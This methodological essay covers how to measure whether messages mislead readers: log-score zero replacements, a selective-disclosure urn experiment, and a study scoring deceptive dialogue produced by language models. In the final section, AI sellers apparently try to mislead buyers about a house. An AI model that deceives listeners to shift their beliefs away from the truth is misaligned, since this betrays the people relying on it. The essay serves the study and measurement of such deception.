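When researchers replace reports of 0 with a small positive number to keep the average log score finite, the number they choose can determine whether the message is judged misleading. Suppose readers who don't see the message all give a true claim a credence of 0.5. Of 100 readers who do see it, 97 report 0.6 and three report 0.

| Number used in place of 0 | Average log score after the message | Change |
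|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.634 | −0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.703 | +0.010 |
| 0.000001 | 0.910 | +0.217 |

The first line shows the message helping readers and the other two show it misleading them, even though all three use the same answers. The average squared error improves from 0.250 to 0.185 and can be calculated without any replacement.

We can't tell from the answers which line is right. On a slider marked in whole percentages, a report of 0 could mean anything below half a percent. The binarized rule also gives people almost no reason to be precise near 0, since someone with a credence of 0.01 who reports 0 lowers her chance of winning by only one in ten thousand.

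A researcher can avoid choosing a number after seeing the data by limiting the answers in advance. *BitBets* describes a version of the log score for training forecasters that caps the confidence users may state. A cap of 99% would produce the first line of the table. It can't recover what the three readers really believed, but it stops the researcher from picking the line that suits her. If the data already contain zeros, she should report how many and recalculate the result with at least one other replacement value.

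### Belief gaps in disclosure experiments

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 414 students that closely resembles the drug company's situation. A sender learned whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had more As and the yellow urn had more Ds. The sender could show the receiver some of the balls but couldn't fake any. The receiver then reported the probability that the urn was red and was paid by the binarized rule. The sender earned more when the reported probability was higher.

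For each message, the target was how often the urn was red when that message was sent, which is what a receiver who understood the senders' behaviour would believe. Farina and colleagues subtracted this target from the receiver's report, so a positive gap means the receiver was too optimistic. They scored one proposition, "the urn is red", and did not subtract the gap of a prior or any other comparison belief. Because the target allows for what senders hid, the gap measures how badly receivers misread a message and excludes the information withheld.

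| Balls the sender saw | Most she could show | Gap, all messages | Gap when she showed as many as she could | Gap when she showed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +6.6 | +5.0 | +9.9 |
| 3 | 3 | +5.2 | −3.3 | +14.6 |
| 10 | 1 | +11.7 | +11.6 | |
| 50 | 1 | +10.0 | +10.1 | |
| 10 | 3 | +5.3 | +4.7 | |
| 50 | 3 | +12.1 | +11.3 | |

The gaps are in percentage points, and the empty cells are cases where senders almost always showed at least one ball. Receivers who saw all three of a sender's balls made no clear error on average, since the gap of −3.3 could be due to chance. Receivers were much too optimistic when the sender showed nothing, a difference that is not visible in the overall gap of +5.2.

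Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. Their average report was 82% when the sender had only one ball and showed an A, and 64% when she had chosen the A from fifty balls. If every sender with an A had shown it, an A chosen from fifty balls would have supported a probability of only about 50%.

Real senders were less ruthless than theory predicts. When senders had fifty balls and could show three, Farina and colleagues classed 17% of them as averse to deception, because they showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. This cost them money, since they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who nearly always showed their best balls. Their restraint made good balls better evidence of a red urn, so a target calculated from theory alone would have exaggerated the receivers' optimism. These senders behaved as if showing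 selected true evidence could be deceptive, although nobody in the experiment rated messages for deception.

If receivers reported beliefs closer to 50% than those they held, that could explain part of the gap after an empty message. An empty message usually meant bad news, so a receiver who moved her report towards 50% would look too optimistic. This tendency can't easily explain the overall gaps, which were positive in all six versions. Half the urns were red, so the targets averaged about 50%, and if everyone moved their reports towards 50% by the same proportion, the errors would cancel out.

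*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which senders also disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers believed the withheld information was more favourable than it was. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious about anything left out, but receivers did not become more suspicious. A measurer who asked receivers only about the disclosed attribute would miss that error.

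### A belief score for deceptive dialogue

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* applies a similar measure to conversations between AI systems. In one of its four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and the propositions are about the house's features, such as whether it has a garage. The other tasks involve nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over objects.

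To compute its score, belief misalignment, the study adds up the absolute differences between the listener's credences and the truth after the conversation, subtracts the same total for the credences before it, and divides the result by the number of things the speaker said. The score therefore uses the truth as its target and the listener's prior beliefs as its baseline. Because it uses absolute differences, it isn't strictly proper.

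To see whether the score matched human judgements, the study had 20 people rate 60 of the conversations for deception on a scale from 1 to 5. It then compared these ratings with five automatic scores.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| How far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Proportion of deceptive statements | 0.672 |
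| Proportion of false statements | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness of the statements, rated by a language model | 0.584 |

The two scores based on the listener's beliefs did best, which supports measuring beliefs instead of counting bad statements. It is less clear that measuring distance from the truth improves on measuring movement alone. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead of 0.05 could be chance. These speakers were also trying to persuade someone, and in such conversations large changes in belief may often be away from the truth. Including honest teachers, who move beliefs a long way towards the truth, would test the difference better.

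The published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes it hard to see whether a conversation misled anyone. Before rescaling, a score is negative when the listener ends up closer to the truth. If the rescaling puts the greatest possible improvement at 0 and the greatest possible harm at 1, then 0.5 means no change, and the average of 0.41 for models with no instruction to deceive would be a slight improvement. A reader would need the original scores to count how many conversations misled the listener.

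The listener's beliefs also came from a language model, which estimated them from the conversation. Human ratings of deception don't show whether those estimates were right, because a rater can recognise a sales trick without knowing what a buyer would have believed. The three-group experiment could check the estimates directly. One group would see only the questions about the house, another would read the seller's side of the conversation, and a third would read the true list of features. If the credences reported by the first two groups were close to the model listener's before and after the conversation, respectively, researchers could use the model for the thousands of conversations that would take too long to test on people.
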